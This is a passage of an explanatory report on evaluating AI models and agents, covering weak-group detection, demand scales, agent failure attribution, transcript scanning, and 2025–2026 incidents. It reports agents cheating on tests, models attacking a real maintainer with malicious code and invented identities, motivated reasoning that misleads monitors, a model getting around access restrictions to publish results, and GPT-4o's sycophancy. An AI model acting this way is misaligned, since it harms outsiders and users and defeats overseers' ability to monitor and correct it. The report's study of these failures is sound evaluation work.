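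A low score can also come from a fault in the test. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, they found a group of requests about ethical and inclusive communication on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to those that refused. An organisation should read a sample of the failures in a group before warning staff about that kind of task.

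### Weak groups that appear by chance

The main danger of this kind of search is that it will flag groups as weak even if none are. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of task, and a company tests it on 200 groups of 25 questions each. The company flags a group if the model gets 13 or fewer right, which happens by chance 4.4% of the time. It will flag about nine groups, and the worst of the 200 will typically score about 44%. A manager who saw only that score would probably stop staff using the model for that kind of task, although the model is as accurate on it as on any other.

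EvalTree is exposed to this problem because it tests many groups at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when they choose the threshold. EvalTree can also report groups of as few as five problems. With a threshold of 60%, it reports a group of five as weak if the model gets all five wrong. A model with 60% accuracy would do this by chance in about 1 in 100 such groups, and a large tree can contain many groups that small.

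The remedy is to split the data in half before searching, find the weak groups in one half, and test them on the other. Suppose the model is really weak on 10 of the 200 groups, answering only 45% of their questions correctly, and each half of the data has 25 questions per group. The expected numbers of flagged groups are as follows.

| True accuracy | Groups | Flagged on the first half | Flagged on both halves |
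|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 190 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| 45% | 10 | 8.2 | 6.7 |

About half of the groups flagged on the first half of the questions are false alarms. Checking them on the second half removes nearly all of these, because luck on one set of questions does not carry over to another. The model's average score on the false alarms is about 50% on the first half, which is why the company flagged them, and returns to 70% on the second. But this method leaves three of the ten real weaknesses unconfirmed, and finding more of them would take more questions per group.

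Statisticians can also reduce false alarms by correcting for the number of comparisons, but the second half of the data gives a fair estimate of the error rate in each group as well. Even a real weakness tends to look worse than it is on the data that revealed it, because the search favours groups where the system also made extra errors by chance. Staff should therefore decide when to check using the error rate from the second half alone.

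The method works only if the cases in the second half are independent of those in the first. If staff asked 20 questions about one contract, all 20 should go in the same half. Otherwise a peculiarity of that contract could make a group look weak in both halves. The company also has to define the groups before it looks at the second half. If it changes a group afterwards, it needs a third set of cases to test the change.

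Zeng and colleagues ran this kind of check on EvalTree as a whole. They placed each new problem in the tree by comparing its embedding with the centre of each cluster, and found that accuracy on problems placed in weak groups was generally below the threshold. This held even when they built the tree from MATH and took the new problems from another collection, CollegeMath. The result supports the method, but it pools many groups, so a company that wants to warn staff about one kind of task still has to test that kind separately.

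### Predicting success from a task's demands

EvalTree can find weaknesses only in the kinds of task for which it has test results, but a company may want to know how a model will do on an untested kind of task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for predicting this, called ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They published a later version of the paper in *Nature* under the same title (2026).

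ADeLe rates how much a task demands of whoever attempts it, using 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, knowledge of five broad fields, how unusual the task is, and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and has a written guide with three example questions for each level. For example, a puzzle might ask where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It may rate 4 for understanding other people's minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

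Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They then ran 15 models on these questions, ranging from OpenAI's early Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1, and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. To keep the demands apart, they counted a question at a given level only if none of its other demands was higher. The curve they fitted has the form

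$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}},$$

where $d$ is the demand, $a$ is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $\theta$ is the model's ability, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If $a$ were 1, it would succeed on 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

An ability measured this way should change little when the mix of questions changes, unlike an average score. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a test with many more copies of the level 5 questions would lower Llama's average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Estimates of abilities above 5 are less reliable, because few questions are that hard and the fitted curve there depends heavily on the assumption that success falls to zero by level 20.

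The ability profile gives a rough forecast. A model whose logical reasoning ability is 2 will probably fail a task that demands level 4 in it, however good the model is at everything else. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate each model's chance of success on a question from the question's 19 ratings. They compared it with two predictors that worked from the question's text. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, and the other was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that they had trained for the purpose.

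The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. The first figure in each cell is the AUROC, which measures how well the predictions rank questions the model got right above those it got wrong. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

| New questions from | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
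|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.840 (4.3) | 0.805 (3.2) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.788 (7.5) | 0.740 (4.7) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.692 (12.1) | 0.480 (11.4) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the trained Llama did, but they were much better calibrated and took far less computation. Their advantage grew as questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the predictor based on word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that it had learned clues that held only in the old benchmarks. A benchmark's average score cannot rank its questions, because it gives them all the same chance of success, so its AUROC is 0.5.

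The bottom row is probably the best guide for a company, because its work will resemble a new benchmark more than a new task in an old one. Predictions in that row were worst for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop to gaps in their set of questions. The 20 benchmarks often made quite different demands, and too few questions were hard enough for the best models to get wrong.

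These predictions could help staff decide which outputs to check. In the first section's example, checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 2%. A predictor whose estimates are typically off by 3.7 points on new material cannot reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one, so staff should not use it to decide which outputs go unchecked. But it could well identify tasks that the model is likely to fail half the time, which are the ones to test or withhold first.

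The ratings also show why a benchmark's name is a poor label for a group of tasks. In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with the abilities their questions require. Nine scored zero for how well the two matched, including one called "Reasoning". A model that does badly on such a test may lack a skill other than the one the test claims to measure.

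Researchers have also tried to derive the dimensions statistically, by looking for patterns in the scores of many models across many benchmarks, but the results have been unstable. According to the ADeLe Team, one such study found three underlying abilities and another found only one, largely because they used different models and benchmarks. ADeLe avoids this instability by fixing its scales in advance and measuring each model separately.

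All 15 models are now old. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it built the first version of ADeLe in March 2025, and it has called for other researchers to help build new versions. *Scales++* (2025) reuses ADeLe's scales to choose small sets of test questions that are cheaper to run. This suggests that others find the ratings useful, but it does not show how well the ratings predict the failures of current models.

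### Whether to trust a language model's labels

EvalTree and ADeLe both depend on labels that a language model assigns. If the labels are wrong, the groups will be wrong too, and checking them against a second half of the data, labelled in the same way, may not reveal the error.

Zhou and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. Five people rated a sample of questions, with an average agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 0.7 is usually good enough, then settled their differences to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings matched the consensus with an average score of 0.86, which the preprint calls an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because if GPT-4o rated every question one level too high, the rank correlation would still be perfect, but a user who compared its ratings with the written guide would be misled.

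For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also tried two other language models as raters, altered the ratings to see how much errors mattered, and tested other sets of categories, including Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals. The ADeLe Team concludes that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as someone tests how well those categories predict a model's results.

Good predictions are evidence for the labels, since random ratings could not predict success on new questions. But they do not show that a label means what its name suggests, because many of the demands rise together. Ratings for forming new concepts had a correlation above 0.8 with two other demands, and harder questions also tended to take longer. A model that seems to fail at logical reasoning may therefore be failing at long questions. Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, but confirming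 one would require an experiment that made questions longer while keeping the logic the same, or made the logic harder while keeping the length the same.

EvalTree's labels have had less independent scrutiny. GPT-4o mini wrote the skill descriptions and, in the main comparisons, also classified which of the new problems tested each skill. If it makes the same error about a skill both times, a poorly formed group can still pass the test.

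Recent work on other labelling tasks suggests that such misunderstandings are common enough to matter. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models on five sets of texts labelled for toxicity, each with its own definition. With every prompting method tested, models tended to label more accurately when their own idea of toxicity was closer to the definition in use. So a written definition may not be enough to make a model apply a company's categories as its staff would. In one comparison in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 82% of texts correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%.

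A labeller that sorts requests by topic with 84% accuracy can hide most of a model's weakness on a rare topic. Suppose a company has 1,000 requests, of which 100 are about tax. The model gets 40% of the tax requests right and 90% of the others. The labeller will correctly mark 84 of the tax requests as tax, but it will also mark 144 of the other 900 as tax. The model's accuracy on these 228 requests will be about 72%, far above its true accuracy of 40% on tax.

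A person who read 50 of those 228 requests would soon notice that most were not about tax. Reading all 228 and removing the mistakes would bring the measured accuracy back to about 40%, with less than a quarter of the work of labelling all 1,000 by hand. This would still miss the 16 tax requests that the labeller had marked as something else, so the person should also check a sample of the requests with other labels.

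## Finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, without a person directing each step. If a company learns that its agent answers only 60% of supplier queries correctly, it knows that staff should check those answers, but not what to repair. The agent may have searched the wrong archive, misread a file or run out of time. Each fault needs a different repair, so someone has to find the step where the agent went wrong.

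### What a transcript contains

The transcript of an agent's run is a record of the task instructions, the agent's messages, and each tool call and its reply. It may also contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, usually reports the share of attempts that succeeded. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that this figure can hide important differences when used alone. Reading the transcripts is slow, though, because each can run to dozens of pages.

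A benchmark score does not show why an agent failed, as a comparison of two OpenAI coding models illustrates. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer, the newer GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex. The research group Transluce re-ran the benchmark and found a gap of 11.4 points. It then used a language-model tool to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (Transluce, 2026) reports that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and that the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. It may not be the better model overall, since leaving out the other tasks probably removes many of the long ones. But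 a company that saw only the scores might have gone back to the older model when it needed to change the time limit, or at least tell the agent about it.

A successful result can mislead too, because an agent may reach the right answer by cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used transcript tools to find and fix such cases in its own tests. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

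### The decisive error

A long run usually contains several mistakes, and many of them do no damage. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let $\tau$ be the run as it happened and $\tau^{(t)}$ the same run with step $t$ corrected. Let $Z$ be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The mistake at step $t$ is decisive if

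$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest.

In an invented example, a company asks a team of agents how much it owes a supplier for January to March. The correct answer is £42,000.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the invoices, their total and a check against the ledger |
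| 2 | Searcher | Finds invoices for all three months and a corrected one for March, but misspells the supplier's name in its notes |
| 3 | Searcher | Passes on the original March invoice, for £18,000, instead of the corrected one, for £15,000 |
| 4 | Reader | Extracts £14,000, £13,000 and £18,000 |
| 5 | Calculator | Adds them up to £45,000 |
| 6 | Reviewer | Approves £45,000 without looking at the ledger |

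The wrong total first appears at step 5, although the calculator worked correctly there. Correcting the spelling at step 2 would not change the result. Correcting step 3 would give £42,000, and correcting step 6 would also have saved the run, because a check against the ledger would have revealed the £3,000 difference. Of these two errors, the one at step 3 is decisive because it came first. The company might still do better to repair the reviewer first, since a working check would also catch errors from other sources.

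Zhang and colleagues' definition allows the steps after the corrected one to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would let someone fix the spelling at step 2, make every later step right as well, and so count a harmless slip as the decisive error. It makes more sense to let later steps change only as far as the correction requires. Even then, someone has to judge what the agents would have done next, and agents often act differently on the same input.

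Engineers can replace that judgement with an experiment if they can restart the run. Suppose they restart it 20 times with the original step 3 and 20 times with the corrected one. With the original, it fails 17 times rather than 20, because the reviewer occasionally does look at the ledger. With the correction, it fails 3 times. The wrong invoice raises the failure rate by about 70 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 48 to 92. Forty runs are enough to identify a mistake this damaging, but identifying one that raised the failure rate by 10 points would take hundreds.

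### Asking a language model to find the error

Restarting runs is expensive, and a company may have thousands of failures to sort through. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the decisive error just by reading the record of a failed run. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that require research on the web or in files. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question. Developers designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand as a general-purpose team of five agents.

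Three experts divided the transcripts among themselves and labelled each failure with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. The three discussed these until they agreed, then checked one another's work. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, the expert had to visit the same websites to see whether the fact was there. The work took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. The labels are still expert opinions about what a correction would have changed.

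Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. In the first, it read the whole transcript and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it considered a mistake. The third was a binary search, in which it chose the half of the transcript that it thought held the error, then halved that part in the same way until one step remained. The table gives the percentage GPT-4o got right when it was not given the correct answer to the original question.

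| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole transcript | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole transcript at once, probably because blaming one agent means comparing it with the others. All three methods did worse than guessing at finding the exact step on the generated teams, whose transcripts have at most ten steps. GPT-4o did better when given the correct answer to the question, and the step-by-step method then found the step 25.5% of the time on those teams. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, averaged over both kinds of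 system, with and without the correct answer.

The step-by-step method's 8.8% on Magentic-One represents about five correct answers in fewer than 60 transcripts. That is about twice the rate of guessing, but the 95% interval, from about 3% to 19%, includes the guessing rate. Accuracy fell as transcripts grew longer, and all three methods scored close to zero on those of 93 to 130 steps. When GPT-4o first named an agent from the whole transcript and then searched only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of cases, but it had to process 70% more text than when going step by step.

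The methods were more useful for counting faults across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That is enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, though a result from one system is weak evidence for a general rule.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were strong reasoning models at the time, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. Today's models may well be, but the transcripts they have to read are also longer.

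### Reading millions of transcripts

By 2026, evaluators were using language models mainly to decide what people should read. AISI's open-source tool Inspect Scout runs "scanners" over transcripts, and some of these scanners are language models that answer a question about each transcript. Scanners turn long records into data that an evaluator can count, and AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends them for finding out why an agent failed as well as how often. AISI's earlier case study of 6,390 transcripts, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, found refusals and faulty tools alongside the agents' own failures. A refusal or a faulty tool lowers the score even if the agent could have done the task.

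In October 2026 AISI released Transect, which builds on Inspect Scout and is meant for very long runs. The evaluator first describes the task's context and lists the behaviours to look for. A language model uses this to label the transcript, and Transect shows the labels on a timeline beside the recorded events, the work of any sub-agents and the amount of text they processed. The paper *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on an AI research task in which agents processed almost 13 million tokens (words or parts of words). The timeline showed much operational work and manuscript writing but little sign of a sustained stage in which the agents formed hypotheses, a pattern no one could see from the finished manuscript's score.

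AISI's *Transect* (2026) acknowledges that the labels can be wrong, so a reviewer can trace any label back to the turns it came from. Pilditch and colleagues also worry that evaluators have too much freedom in setting up a language model's analysis and could reach different conclusions from the same run. Storing the list of behaviours in a reusable file lets others repeat the analysis, but it doesn't ensure that the list is good.

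A scan can also miss incidents because they are in transcripts it doesn't cover. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. It had overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that misses half of all incidents on average would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time.

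### Why Mythos 5 acted outside its authorised scope

AISI had an incident of its own that July, while testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

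Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The usual calculation, which assumes that the runs were independent, would put the true rate between about 11% and 35%. But some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the real uncertainty is larger.

AISI's first explanation came from reading the transcripts. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. The prompt could not be the whole cause, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds. Reading transcripts can show that one condition isn't the whole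 cause, but it can't separate the effects of conditions that every run shared.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI experiment that used summaries of an agent's run. When a run grows too long for a model to take in, software replaces the earlier part with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the replies so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it whether continuing would be harmful or out of scope.

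With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The experiment makes it hard to argue that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. It also suggests that an explicit prohibition matters a great deal. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably stress the three runs in which the model ignored the prohibition, because an agent that disobeys such an instruction 12% of the time is not safe to leave alone. But the model obeyed in the other 22 runs, which is evidence about the cause of the attacks. The original task contained no such prohibition, and adding one might have prevented most attacks from that point on.

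Anthropic replayed a run from one point in its transcript with different models, keeping the situation the same. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The difference must come from the models, although the other three were continuing a run that Mythos 5 had started and might never have reached that point themselves.

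AISI's replays began late in the run, just before the malicious submission. The decisive error may have come much earlier, when the agent first turned from the simulated network to outsiders, and finding it would require restarting the run from several points. Replays also can't explain why training produced a model that behaves this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause was training that favoured finishing the task, but they had too little information about Anthropic's methods to test this.

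To check whether the behaviour was peculiar to one run, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. The researchers therefore could not tell whether these models behaved better or were just better at recognising tests. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where doing so is easier.

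### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Asking an agent why it did something can be a poor way to find out. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 said when asked directly that attacking would harm a real person, but it attacked when it resumed the task from the same summary. Five of the other six models in the comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some of them the gap depended on how the question was worded.

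When a model answers a question about its conduct, it writes new text. It can read the transcript, as an investigator can, but it may have no reliable access to what made it act. It may give the explanation that sounds most plausible, or the one that training has rewarded. The chain of thought is somewhat less doubtful, because the model writes it before acting and it can influence the action, but it may also leave out what mattered. In the replays where models attacked, only 11% to 57% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

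Even when models give reasons, the reasons can be bad. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was a simulated character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Part of the pattern could instead arise because the maintainer really was human, so models that argued for the true conclusion had good evidence to cite and little need for bad arguments. A fairer test would include cases where the convenient answer is true. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a simple lack of ability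 does not explain them.

Bad reasons also weaken monitoring. A second model reviewing transcripts may miss a real attack if it accepts the agent's claim that the target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded its monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason.

The model's words can still be useful. AISI's researchers say they could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought, and it gave them the hypothesis that their experiment tested. An investigator can draw hypotheses from what a model says, then check them against the recorded tool calls and against what the agent does when the facts change.

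### Turning incidents into tests

Once developers know how an agent failed, they can recreate the situation and test every later version in it. OpenAI did this after limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that existing tests had not caught. In one, someone had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed a benchmark's conflicting instructions, got around its access restrictions and published the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another failure, each step looked acceptable by itself, but together the steps amounted to an attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions.

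OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, and gave users a better view of what the agent was doing. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It also claimed that improvement on the new tests had led to safer behaviour in production.

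The claim is plausible, since tests taken from real use resemble real use more than invented tests do. But OpenAI gave no figures to support the claim, and it had changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time, so an improvement in production could have come from any of them. An agent also does not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so if it behaves well in a replay, the cause may be the repair or just chance. Only repeated replays of the old and new set-ups can distinguish the two.

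A developer can also train a model to pass existing tests without making the model safer elsewhere. To detect this, the developer can hold back some incidents from different kinds of task, much as a company holds back half its data when it searches for weak groups.

OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the model was used in that time, which OpenAI did not report. If the earlier model had circumvented the safeguards once in every 500 sessions, OpenAI would need about 1,500 sessions without an incident to claim with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

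## Two 2025 faults that developers' tests missed

A developer can turn an incident into a test only after someone notices it. In 2025 users noticed two faults in widely used chatbots that the developers' tests had missed. One appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI released a new version of the model behind it. The other was in the software and computers that ran Claude; Anthropic had not changed the models themselves.

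### How the GPT-4o update passed its review

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, when about 500 million people used the product each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the model told one user that a café serving soggy cereal had potential, although the user had proposed it as a joke. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

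On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it involved | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
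| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge its behaviour | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small A/B test | A small number of users try the new version | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process. The company's safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and it reviewed general behaviour less formally. It also says it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The risk was well known. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries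 note that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

A basic test is fairly easy to build. A developer could ask the old and new versions of a model the same 200 factual questions twice, once plainly and once after the user has stated a wrong opinion. If the old version drops a correct answer after hearing the wrong opinion in 16 of the 200 pairs and the new one does so in 40, the developer can weigh that regression against the favourable results. This test would not detect gushing praise for a bad business plan, which a person or another model would have to judge.

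Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers warned of the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI acknowledges that it was wrong to give users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

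### Why the A/B test was favourable

In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be sampling error must come from the version. But the company learns only about the outcomes it records. OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Users could easily have done both because the new version flattered them.

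The test was also too similar to the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So OpenAI trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then tested it by measuring their approval. A model trained this way should do well in such a test whether it has become more useful or only more agreeable. Including more users would have measured approval more precisely, but it still wouldn't have shown which of these had happened.

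Short tests can also miss delayed harms, because people may enjoy praise today and months later regret the decision it encouraged. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. Small tests can miss rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 people on each version would include about seven such users per version. If the new version raised that number to ten, chance could easily explain the difference.

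The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including better use of memory and fresher data, before combining them in one model. Each had looked beneficial alone, but in an early assessment OpenAI said that together they may have made the model sycophantic. To find out how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it and measure the difference.

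### Rolling back and changing the rules

Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic, and these included the restored March version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. A test that only compares a new model with its predecessor would have passed any version as sycophantic as the March one, so developers also need a fixed limit on sycophancy.

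OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so users had little reason to reconsider how far to trust advice from a product they already knew. The rule on testers' judgement addresses the April decision most directly, but it still depends on managers being willing to delay a version that users like.

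### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

Anthropic's fault came from its serving system, the software and hardware that send each request to a server, run the model and select the words of the reply. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API (an interface for other software), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs it on three families of chips. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September.

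| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Models affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | New routing rules from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Misconfigured servers made very unlikely tokens likely | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back by 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back from 4 September |

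The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

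A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users, because each user sends so many. If 0.8% of requests are consistently misrouted, someone who sends 45 separately routed requests has about a 30% chance that at least one reaches the wrong server. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request reached the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

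The second bug was easier to see. It could put Thai or Chinese characters into an answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error into a program. It came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google.

The third bug had a longer history. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving system then picks one from the most likely. On TPUs, several chips share this work, and some steps used more precise arithmetic than others. Steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes didn't, and the system dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix what it believed was the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, which sometimes made a fast method for finding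 the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

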